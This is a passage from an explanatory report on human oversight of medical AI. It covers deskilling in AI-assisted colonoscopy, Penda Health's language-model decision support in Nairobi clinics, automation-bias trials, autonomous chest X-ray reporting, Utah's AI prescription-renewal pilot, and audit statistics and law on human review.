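Monitoring the AI alone would not reveal the problem. The laboratory examines only what doctors remove, so adenomas that both the doctor and the software miss never enter the records. The software therefore appears to have marked 90 of 96 adenomas (94%) with the first doctor and 90 of 93 (97%) with the second. Its measured sensitivity rises because the doctor has become worse at finding the adenomas it misses. The faulty update would also look less serious with the second doctor, with an apparent sensitivity of 83% instead of 71%.

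### Practising without AI

In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that some change in skills is acceptable, as it was with calculators and autopilot. If software reliably spots polyps, doctors can concentrate on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to remove. But they want hospitals to schedule periods of routine work or simulation with the AI off, so that doctors keep the skills they need when the software fails.

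The evidence for this remedy is mixed. The Polish doctors already had the AI off for nearly half their examinations, far more than most hospitals would schedule, and their unaided detection still fell. If the AI caused that fall, alternating days did not prevent it. The Japanese doctors also divided their work between rooms with and without AI but showed no decline. Norway's results suggest that a complete break might work better than alternating days, but nobody has compared the two.

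Doctors who practise on patients without AI will also miss more adenomas. If AI raises the detection rate by about five percentage points, as it did in the veterans' hospitals, every 100 examinations without it will leave about five patients with adenomas that the doctor would have found with it. Most of these adenomas will be tiny. Simulation avoids this harm, but watching for polyps on a recorded video does not test how well a doctor handles the camera.

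### Tracking each doctor

Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately. This is easy in principle, since many already calculate each doctor's detection rate. A trial registration on MedPath describes a dashboard that does so for American veterans' hospitals. But these hospitals did not record which examinations used AI, so they could not separate the two figures. About three-quarters of the endoscopists who answered a survey there said they used the AI in more than 80% of screening and follow-up examinations, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, though a quarter of those surveyed worried about relying on it too much. Such frequent use leaves few unassisted examinations to count.

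Even with good records, hospitals would struggle to detect a small decline in one doctor's performance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22%, a hospital would need about 800 of the doctor's unassisted examinations from before it introduced the AI and 800 from afterwards. The Polish doctors averaged 42 each in the earlier period. A doctor doing ten unassisted examinations a week would take a year and a half to complete the second 800. Detecting a fall by half, to 14%, would require only about 130 in each period. Hospitals can therefore monitor individual doctors for large declines, perhaps with the CUSUM chart described earlier, but they will have to pool results across a department to detect smaller ones.

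Measuring how a doctor conducts the examination might reveal a change in skill sooner than counting adenomas. Northwestern University's *Novel AI Tool Rapidly Measures Colonoscopy Quality* (2026) announces software that rates the quality of a colonoscopy from its video. Whether such ratings can detect deskilling remains to be tested.

### Learning before the AI is switched on

Trainees who use AI may never acquire the skill in the first place. In another letter about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov propose regular sessions without AI for trainees, formal tests of competence, and extra teaching on serrated polyps, which are flat and harder to see. They add that professional societies are writing training guidelines based on very little evidence.

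The existing evidence does not clearly favour keeping AI away from beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later work of six endoscopists who had trained with or without AI, and reported better results for those who had trained with it. With so few people, differences in talent or teaching could easily explain that result. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, an October 2026 meta-analysis of five randomised trials, found that AI helps these doctors while they are using it. It identifies the effect on their later unaided work as the priority question for research. A trial could answer that question by randomly assigning trainees to learn with or without AI, then testing all of them without it.

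## Primary care in Nairobi: a language model that checks clinicians' decisions

AI Consult, a tool in the clinics of the Kenyan company Penda Health, uses a language model to check what a clinician has written after examining a patient. It acts later than polyp-detection software, which draws its boxes while the doctor is still searching.

Penda's 16 clinics in and around Nairobi handle more than 1,000 visits a day. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship. Clinical officers often have no senior colleague to ask. Penda built the tool on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and OpenAI contributed computing credits and technical advice.

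### From a button to a background check

In the first version, which Penda introduced in February 2024, clinicians had to click a button to get the model's comments. Use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months, according to *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026). But clinicians tended not to click when a case looked familiar, so the tool was unlikely to catch mistakes they made when they felt sure. Obong'o and colleagues advised developers to look for alternatives to making clinicians request comments.

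*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by Kenyan doctors of 1,469 visits in which clinicians had used the button. The doctors found a safety concern in the clinician's original notes in 547 visits, and in 118 of these (22%) the clinician removed or reduced the risk after reading the model's advice. They also found potentially harmful advice from the model in 115 visits, and in 67 of these (58%) the clinician's final notes included it. Follow-up found no patient who had come to harm as a result.

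Clinicians seem to have followed bad advice much more readily than good advice. When the researchers reviewed the 37 most serious cases, most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. Clinicians can "follow" such advice by doing nothing, whereas following a good correction means changing the plan. This may explain part of the difference and make it less worrying.

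The second version, from January 2025, runs automatically, as Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Each time the clinician finishes a part of the record (the main complaint, notes, tests, diagnosis or drugs) and moves on, the software sends the model everything written so far and a summary of local guidelines. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

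| Signal | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concern | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | A bell, which the clinician can open or ignore |
| Red | Possible danger to the patient | A pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge before going on |

Clinicians can keep their original decision even after a red signal. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, described a useful yellow signal in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a story by the American broadcaster NPR. She thought a four-month-old boy had a cold, but the signal flagged his fast heart rate and included an instruction to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

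Much of the design work went into deciding when the check should run and what should trigger a warning. Penda first tried running it when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. In testing, gaps in the patient's history triggered so many red signals that Penda relaxed the rule, though a missing temperature or pulse still triggers one. Penda added the green tick because without it clinicians waited to see whether a warning would appear.

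### What the 2025 study measured

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covers 20,589 visits to 57 clinicians who had the tool and 18,990 visits to 49 who did not. The model ran silently for the second group, so the researchers could see which warnings those clinicians would have received. OpenAI funded the study, and some of its staff were among the researchers.

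A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes of 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing that the study involved an AI tool. They used a five-point scale, on which the two lowest ratings meant a clinically meaningful error. The table shows results for March and April, with February for comparison. The error rates are calculated from the reductions that Korom and colleagues report.

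| | Errors without the tool | Errors with it | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) | Reduction in February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% (22 to 41) | 17% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1 to 19) | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7 to 24) | 6% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7 to 18) | 4% |

Even with the tool, about half of the treatment plans contained an error by this standard, which counts missing advice to the patient as well as wrong drugs. Two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Since the raters didn't know which clinicians had the tool, their disagreement would tend to hide a real difference rather than create a false one.

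A greater concern is that the physicians saw only the notes. AI Consult encourages clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study the typical note was 600 characters for clinicians with the tool, compared with 490 in the other group. A fuller note can get a better rating for the same care, which may be why history-taking improved most. Longer notes are a less convincing explanation for the finding that clinicians with the tool prescribed the wrong drugs less often.

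Penda telephoned patients eight days after the visit, but only 39% answered. Of those, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients' behaviour was a doubtful guide to the quality of care. Those who had received an inappropriate drug were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%), presumably because some had wanted the drug.

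### When clinicians ignored the warnings

In February the tool had made little difference to diagnosis or treatment. Penda could see part of the reason in its "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last signal on any part of the record was red. When a clinician changes the plan in response to a red signal, the model checks again and the signal usually turns yellow or green. At the start, the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, although only one group could see the warnings.

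Penda sent staff to watch clinicians at work in every clinic. They found that the software slowed down when many people used it at once, so warnings came late. Engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the drugs, which made any warning useless. Penda coached them to write during the visit.

It also chose a respected clinician at each clinic to explain the tool, and discussed real cases in which a red warning had improved care. Each clinician with the tool received their left-in-red rate and their rank among colleagues, which surprised many. By the end of the study, the rate had dropped to 20% in the AI group and was still 40% in the other group.

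The model was the same throughout, so a clinic that buys the software without the repairs and coaching might get February's results. But the study can't show which change mattered most, because the two came close together, every clinician in the AI group got both, and those clinicians were also gaining practice.

Korom and colleagues considered the deaths of two patients potentially preventable. One was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, seen early in the first month by a clinician who had the tool. The model produced several red warnings that recommended oxygen and another check of the infant's breathing, but the pop-ups were still unreliable and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. The other patient was a young adult with chest pain in the group whose clinicians did not have the tool. During the visit, the model had flagged the need for a closer examination of the heart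 and lungs without alerting the clinician.

### What the left-in-red rate can hide

The left-in-red rate measures agreement with the model, so its value as a target depends on how good the model's judgement is. Korom and colleagues checked that judgement by comparing the final signals with the physicians' ratings.

| Final signal | Diagnosis errors | Treatment errors | Errors in choice of tests |
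|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

The colours matched the physicians' judgements fairly well for diagnosis and treatment, but gave no useful information about tests. The physicians considered over half of the diagnoses left in red acceptable, so clinicians who ignored a red warning on a diagnosis were often right.

Pressure to lower the rate could therefore encourage automation bias. Among the clinicians who heeded warnings most, the rate fell from about 20% to zero, but it would have fallen the same way whether they were careful or gave in to every warning. The green tick carries a similar risk, since a clinician who takes it to mean "correct" will be wrong about one diagnosis in five.

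The first signal in each part of the record reflects the clinician's work before any feedback on that part. In the AI group, the share of visits with an initial red signal fell from 45% to 35%, while in the other group it stayed between 45% and 50%. This suggests that clinicians learned to avoid some mistakes, the opposite of the deskilling that researchers suspect in colonoscopy. They may also have learned to write notes that the model rates well. A test with the tool switched off for everyone would help separate these two effects, but the study did not include one.

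### The trial of patients' outcomes

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested whether better-rated notes meant healthier patients. Their trial began four days after the first study ended. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and OpenAI had no role in its design or analysis.

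The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the comparison group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

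The raw rate was slightly higher with the tool but the adjusted odds were lower, probably because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585.

In an invented example, a clinic with many seriously ill patients has 30 failures among 1,000 patients with the tool (3%) and 16 among 400 without it (4%). A second clinic has one failure among 200 patients with the tool (0.5%) and eight among 800 without it (1%). The failure rate is lower with the tool at both clinics, yet the totals are 31 failures with it and 24 without, among 1,200 patients each. The NPR story on Michigan Public's site gives the trial's result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, but only the adjusted figure shows that decrease.

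The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic for a tool that only gives advice. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference.

The other results were mixed. Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 of the visits and were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and treatment plan when the clinician had the tool. But the trial found no clear improvement in the use of malaria drugs or of antibiotics for fever, or in the care of high blood pressure and malnutrition. Spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient with the tool, more than the four cents it cost to run the model.

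The family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and the clinicians' responses to them. They judged the advice and the response separately, which avoids the main weakness of the left-in-red rate. They considered 92% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians considered only 28.4% of these responses justified. Because little of the advice was bad, most of the unjustified responses must have been failures to act fully on good advice.

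That may be one reason the effect on patients was small or absent. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use the tool, because they wanted to test it under routine conditions. The clinicians in the comparison group may also have performed better than usual, because many had probably already learned from the tool. In 2024, Penda had offered the button to clinicians throughout its network and the background check to half of those in the first study.

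### Reading the advice before deciding

If the background check misses an error, the clinician's decision stands, and the patient is usually no worse off than without the tool. But a wrong red warning can lead a clinician to abandon a good plan. The danger is greater when a clinician reads the model's answer first, because a wrong answer can then shape the whole diagnosis.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), summarised in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, reports a trial of how doctors cope with wrong advice. The 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o, which about 70% did. The researchers put serious mistakes into the advice for one group and gave the other group advice without errors. Doctors given the flawed advice scored significantly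 lower for diagnostic reasoning, even though they had the training and could have ignored the model.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer trial of a way to reduce the problem. In the trial, 72 doctors trained to use AI worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical rating of the advice, averaged from three other kinds of language model. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

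Penda's traffic light rates the clinician's work, while this one rates the model's. Like Stanford's brain-bleed monitor, this one will falsely reassure the doctor if all the models make the same mistake. The trial also can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure.

Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of the cases, whereas the Kenyan physicians considered only 4% of red-warning advice unsafe or inappropriate. The experiments therefore show that doctors can be misled, but give little idea of how often it would happen in a clinic. They also had no group that wrote down a diagnosis before seeing the advice. The case for Penda's order is plausible, and the breast-screening studies support it, but a direct comparison would be better evidence.

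### Other clinics and stronger models

Penda was unusually well prepared to use the tool. It had used electronic records since 2017. An earlier system of automatic reminders and other improvements had raised its clinicians' adherence to national guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year. It also had laboratories and pharmacies on site, so clinicians could act on much of the tool's advice. A rural clinic with paper records could not run the tool, and one where clinicians write their notes in the evening would get every warning too late.

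The benefit might still be larger in a clinic with lower standards, because there would be more errors to catch. There may be fewer errors in richer countries, where a fully trained doctor sees the patient. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* warns that nobody has yet evaluated whether the findings apply in those countries. Clinicians also complained that the model sometimes recommended drugs they could not get. Its thresholds would need adjusting in a new setting too. The earlier version treated an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude.

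GPT-4o is now an old model. Penda chose it partly for its speed, since more capable reasoning models took longer to answer and a late warning is of little use. A stronger model that is also fast would probably find more of the errors that GPT-4o marked green. It could do less about the warnings that clinicians already ignore, because GPT-4o's advice in those cases was mostly good. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compares five newer models with Kenyan clinicians on written cases, but tests of this kind measure the quality of the answers, not whether clinicians act on them.

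Better advice could also lead to the kind of over-reliance that Lång and colleagues warn of in breast screening. Changing the model would disrupt Penda's monitoring too. If a new model gave fewer red signals, the left-in-red rate would fall without any clinician acting differently. Penda could detect this by running the old and new models silently on the same visits before the switch, or by keeping a group of clinicians who don't see the warnings, as it did in 2025.

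## Withdrawing human review: normal chest X-rays and prescription renewals

At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the MASAI trial, and Penda's clinicians could overrule the model. Software can also handle routine cases without human review. A chest X-ray that looks normal may not need a radiologist, and a patient who has taken the same blood-pressure drug for years may not need a doctor to renew the prescription. A reviewer would change nothing in most of these cases, but without one, hospitals and regulators need another way to find the software's mistakes.

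### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

Chest X-rays account for about 40% of diagnostic imaging, and Britain has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, according to *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026). An estimated 330,000 X-rays of all kinds have been waiting more than 30 days for a report. The paper proposes letting software sort chest X-rays into normal and abnormal, report the normal ones itself and leave the rest to radiologists. The doctor who ordered the X-ray could still ask for a radiologist's opinion.

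The main danger is that a patient with a tumour gets a normal report. Developers therefore set the threshold so that the software passes anything doubtful to a radiologist. In the studies Nash and colleagues cite, such thresholds gave sensitivities above 99% but specificities of only 28% to 67%.

In an invented example, a hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays, 4,000 of them abnormal, and the software's sensitivity is 99%.

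| Specificity | Normal scans reported as normal | Abnormal scans reported as normal | Share of scans no radiologist reads | Share of automatic reports that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 1,680 | 40 | 17% | 2.3% |
| 67% | 4,020 | 40 | 41% | 1.0% |

Even with a sensitivity of 99%, at least one automatic report in 100 is wrong. To reduce that to one in 1,000 at the higher specificity, the software would need a sensitivity of about 99.9%. At the lower specificity, it would also send radiologists 4,320 normal scans marked as abnormal, which could lead to needless follow-up tests.

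Sensitivity does not show how serious the missed findings are. An early lung cancer and an old rib fracture each count as one miss. Definitions of a normal scan also vary between studies. One study cited by Nash and colleagues separated normal scans, with no abnormality of any kind, from "unremarkable" ones with minor findings. Software allowed to report both kinds will save more work, but its error rate is not directly comparable with that of software limited to normal scans. Nash and colleagues want professional bodies or regulators to settle the definition before hospitals use such software.

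Even a correct normal report can mislead. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan whatever the X-ray shows, but software that analyses only the image can't take the patient's smoking history or symptoms into account.

Radiologists miss findings too, so the software's miss rate should be compared with theirs. Nash and colleagues propose that the software should at least meet the Royal College of Radiologists' standards for people who report chest X-rays.

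### How many scans to audit

Radiology departments usually look for errors by comparing different readers' reports, which they can't do if no radiologist has read the scan. Waiting for complaints is unlikely to be enough, because people report few of the problems they have with medical devices. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random selection of the scans the software classified as normal.

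Suppose they read n of these scans and find no errors. If the software's true error rate is p, the chance of that result is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the error rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance of finding no errors in 3,000 scans is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. An audit that finds no errors in 3,000 scans therefore rules out an error rate of 1 in 1,000 or more with 95% confidence. In general, if an audit finds no errors in n scans, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

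| Scans audited without finding an error | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the audit finds one error, the hospital needs about 4,700 scans to rule out the same rate, and if it finds two, about 6,300. Even software with a true error rate of 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has a 78% chance of making at least one error in a sample of 3,000, so a hospital should plan to read more than 3,000 scans.

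A hospital that issues 20,000 automatic reports a year and audits 5% of them will need three years to audit 3,000 scans. If the manufacturer updates the software in the meantime, the earlier audits will apply to a version no longer in use. Hospitals with the same version could pool their audits, although a pooled figure might hide a fault at one hospital or a problem in one group of patients. Nash and colleagues note that some studies found lower sensitivity in ethnic minorities. If a group makes up a tenth of the sample, 3,000 scans include only 300 from that group, which is enough to rule out an error rate of 1% in the group but not 0.1%.

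The calculation also assumes the auditors catch every error. If they miss one in five, the hospital needs 3,750 scans instead of 3,000. They will probably miss more if they know the software has labelled every scan in the audit normal, since radiologists look less carefully when they expect to find nothing.

Mixing the audited scans into the ordinary worklist without a label would help with this. It would also let radiologists keep seeing normal scans. Nash and colleagues suspect that radiologists who see only abnormal scans may lose their sense of what normal looks like, and suggest giving them some normal ones at random. Trainees, who need to learn what normal looks like, could re-read others.

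### Utah's prescription renewals

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew prescriptions through a chatbot made by the company Doctronic. In the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state agreed not to enforce some of its licensing rules against the company for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to a year.

The patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records, then asks why the patient takes the drug and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it sends the pharmacy a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal marked as coming from an AI. It can't start a new drug or change a dose.

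The original list had 192 drugs, including contraceptives, blood thinners and common treatments for high blood pressure, high cholesterol, diabetes, asthma and depression. It left out controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics.

A case goes to a doctor licensed in Utah if the pharmacy record shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if the patient's answers conflict or suggest a complication, or if guidelines don't cover the case. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. Review of the remaining cases shrinks in three phases.

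| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the renewal reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Press accounts of the phases differ. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that phase 2 will sample 10% of cases.

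### What 250 patients can establish

If doctors reviewed 250 renewals and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/250, or 1.2%. That would mean 1,200 wrong renewals in every 100,000. But the 250 in the agreement refers to patients, not renewals, and the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months. If each patient made one request, doctors would review about 180 renewals, and the true error rate could be as high as 1.7% even if they found no errors.

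A rare but serious harm would probably not appear in the sample. If one renewal in 1,000 caused a dangerous bleed, there would be a 78% chance of seeing none in 250 renewals. The sample also averages little more than one patient per drug. Becker's Hospital Review describes a separate 250 renewals for each of the list's nine classes, which would be much better, but the limit within each class would still be 1.2%.

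Phase 2 would lower the overall limit to about 0.24% if doctors reviewed all 1,250 patients' decisions and found no errors. If they checked only 100 of the second group, the limit would be about 0.9%. Progress in phase 3 depends on the number of renewals. At 1,000 renewals a month, doctors would review 50 to 100 of them each month and take two and a half to five years to reach 3,000 reviews.

### What the doctors found

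The pilot was still in phase 1 after seven months. Fierce Healthcare reported that, in the first five months, the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the software's recommended renewals and wanted more information about the other 9%. A second doctor then reviewed those cases. For 97% of recommended renewals, at least one of the two doctors considered the renewal appropriate.

The 97% is probably too high, because only the cases that the first doctor questioned got a second opinion. A second doctor might also have questioned some of the 91% that the first one approved. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the software about as often as with each other. To establish that, two doctors would have to review the same cases independently, including those that neither had reason to doubt.

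The remaining 3% of renewals are not necessarily harmful. About three months into the pilot, the state's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page rated the risk in reported disagreements "minor-to-moderate" or lower, based on Doctronic's own analyses, and said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. But with 3% in question, the calculation for an audit without errors no longer applies. If the 97% came from 180 renewals, about five would be in question, and the upper limit on the rate of questionable renewals would be nearly 6%.

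The software also sent 28% of requests to a doctor. Doctors considered 31% of its clinical escalations overly cautious, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That might be sensible, but it would lower the approval threshold after doctors had checked the software at a stricter one. The extra approvals would be borderline cases, and the earlier reviews would provide little evidence about them.

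### What neither the software nor the reviewer could see

Doctors judged the renewals on the information the software had gathered. If a patient had developed kidney disease but not mentioned it, the doctor would probably have approved the renewal too, and the case would have counted as agreement.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges this gap. A pharmacy record shows which drugs a patient collected, but not blood tests, blood-pressure readings, new diagnoses or a hospital doctor's decision to stop a drug. Those details matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers.

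The office still decided against requiring access to the patient's full medical record. It argued that many ordinary renewals are also made with little information. Utah pharmacists, for example, can already give a 30-day emergency refill without asking the prescriber. Requiring the full record would also exclude many of the people the pilot might help most, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and that it note the reasons of those who refuse.

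This is a reasonable compromise if many patients would otherwise run out of tablets. But nobody yet knows how often that happens, and the state said after three months that it had no robust evidence of benefit.

The memorandum also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and adding checks for several others. Before each renewal of certain blood thinners, the software would ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, new painkillers and planned operations, and would send any "yes" answer to a doctor. Patients would also need up-to-date blood tests, a doctor's visit at about 90 days and a review every six months. These proposals seem inconsistent with the office's assurance, in the same document, that the list already left out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

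The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had begun. In April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot, according to the reply from the state's licensing division and AI office (DOPL and OAIP, 2026). The board's chair, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that patients' circumstances have often changed when they return after six months (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). In a letter, the American College of Physicians (ACP) opposes any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence.

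The state has since begun an independent evaluation, which the original plan lacked, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. In October it also approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). In one of them, software from Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). A first prescription is a harder test than a renewal because the patient has not already taken the drug safely.

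### Whether a reviewer makes care safer

The case for keeping a doctor in these arrangements depends on how well doctors catch errors, and several critics think they catch them poorly. In *Clinician in the loop* (*The BMJ*, 2026), Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe an endocrinologist who sees a harmless cyst on a thyroid scan, but an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. A doctor who accepts the result may send the patient for a needless biopsy, while one who rejects it has to justify the decision and may be liable if the tool was right. They argue that this shifts responsibility for the software's safety from its developers to clinicians who are already short of time.

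In a *Lancet* viewpoint that Pakenham-Walsh (2026) summarises, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues call human oversight "symbolic" when time pressure and automation bias reduce it to a quick approval. They want organisations that design and deploy the tools to bear more of the liability, and communities to have the power to suspend harmful systems.

Studies described earlier support the claim that a reviewer is not a reliable failsafe. Hospital doctors' accuracy fell by 11 percentage points when they saw a biased model's predictions, although they were free to reject them. Doctors who chose patients for care management corrected very little of the spending score's bias. But review is not always a formality, since radiologists in MASAI and PRAIM rejected many of the software's suggestions.

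A commentary in *npj Digital Medicine* by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen sets four conditions for human review to work. The Duke Health AI Evaluation & Governance Program's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists them as knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene. Utah's phase 1 doctors had the authority and could stop a renewal before it reached the pharmacy. In phase 2 they still have the authority, but the patient may already have taken the drug. The doctors also had no information about the patient beyond what the software had, and the four conditions do not cover this.

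In a *JAMA* article described in EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, Vinod Khosla, Neal Khosla, Ezekiel Emanuel and others argue that, given doctors' limitations, AI alone could do better than either doctors or doctors using AI, so keeping a human in the loop may make care worse. Vinod Khosla is a venture capitalist and Neal Khosla runs a health technology company, so they may have a financial interest in the answer. Doctors have an interest too, and 99% of physicians in a survey EMARKETER cites said they should keep the final say.

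The Khoslas' argument is arithmetically possible. Suppose a reviewer corrects 40% of the software's wrong decisions but overturns 3% of its right ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 decisions.

| Software's error rate | Errors without review | Errors corrected | Errors the reviewer adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 80 | 24 | 144 |
| 2% | 20 | 8 | 29 | 41 |

This reviewer reduces errors on balance only if the software is wrong more than about 7% of the time, so the same reviewer can begin to add more errors than they correct as the software improves. The errors may not be equally serious, though. If the eight corrected errors are missed cancers and the 29 new ones are unnecessary scans, the review is probably still worthwhile. In Utah, the first doctor questioned about nine renewals in 100, and about three were still in question after a second doctor's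 opinion. The six needless queries matter little if they only cause a short delay.

The evidence on real doctors is mixed. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) reports that AI alone can outperform doctors who have access to it on complex reasoning tasks. However, it adds that such studies don't reflect the breadth of clinical practice and that many participants had never used advanced generative AI. The breast-screening experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues allows a direct comparison on images.

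| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 81% | 67% | 74% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% | 82.5% |
| Radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% | 80.5% |

The last column is a simple average because half of the women had cancer. By that measure, the AI did slightly better alone than with radiologists, but it missed 31% of the cancers, while the radiologists who used it missed 25%. The high share of cancers in the test set had also made the radiologists quicker to raise false alarms.

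Neither MASAI nor Penda's trial had a group in which AI worked alone. The Kenyan physicians thought Penda's clinicians often failed to act on good advice, which fits the Khoslas' view, but a model that controlled treatment directly would also have carried out its bad advice. These studies don't justify a general rule for or against review. A trial that randomly assigned chest X-rays and renewals to software alone or software with a reviewer, and tracked patients' outcomes, would provide the missing evidence.

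### What the law requires

Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) explain in *The EU AI Act* that Article 26(2) requires hospitals using high-risk AI to assign its oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. This overlaps with van de Sande and colleagues' conditions but does not mention time. Breaches of the rules for high-risk systems can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Dennstädt and colleagues say these rules generally apply from August 2026, but AI in medical devices has the later deadline described above.

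The article requires hospitals to appoint overseers, which is different from having a person check every output. The company Oxipit already has a CE mark, which allows a product to be sold in Europe, for software that reports chest X-rays on its own when they show no abnormality.

Nash and colleagues say that autonomous reporting is currently illegal in Britain because the rules on medical radiation require a human to sign off each report. Even if Parliament changed those rules, data-protection law lets people opt out of important decisions made entirely by a machine, so hospitals would still need a radiologist for patients who refused. Many might refuse, since only 5% of respondents in a survey that Nash and colleagues cite supported autonomous AI in radiology, although 80% supported AI in general.

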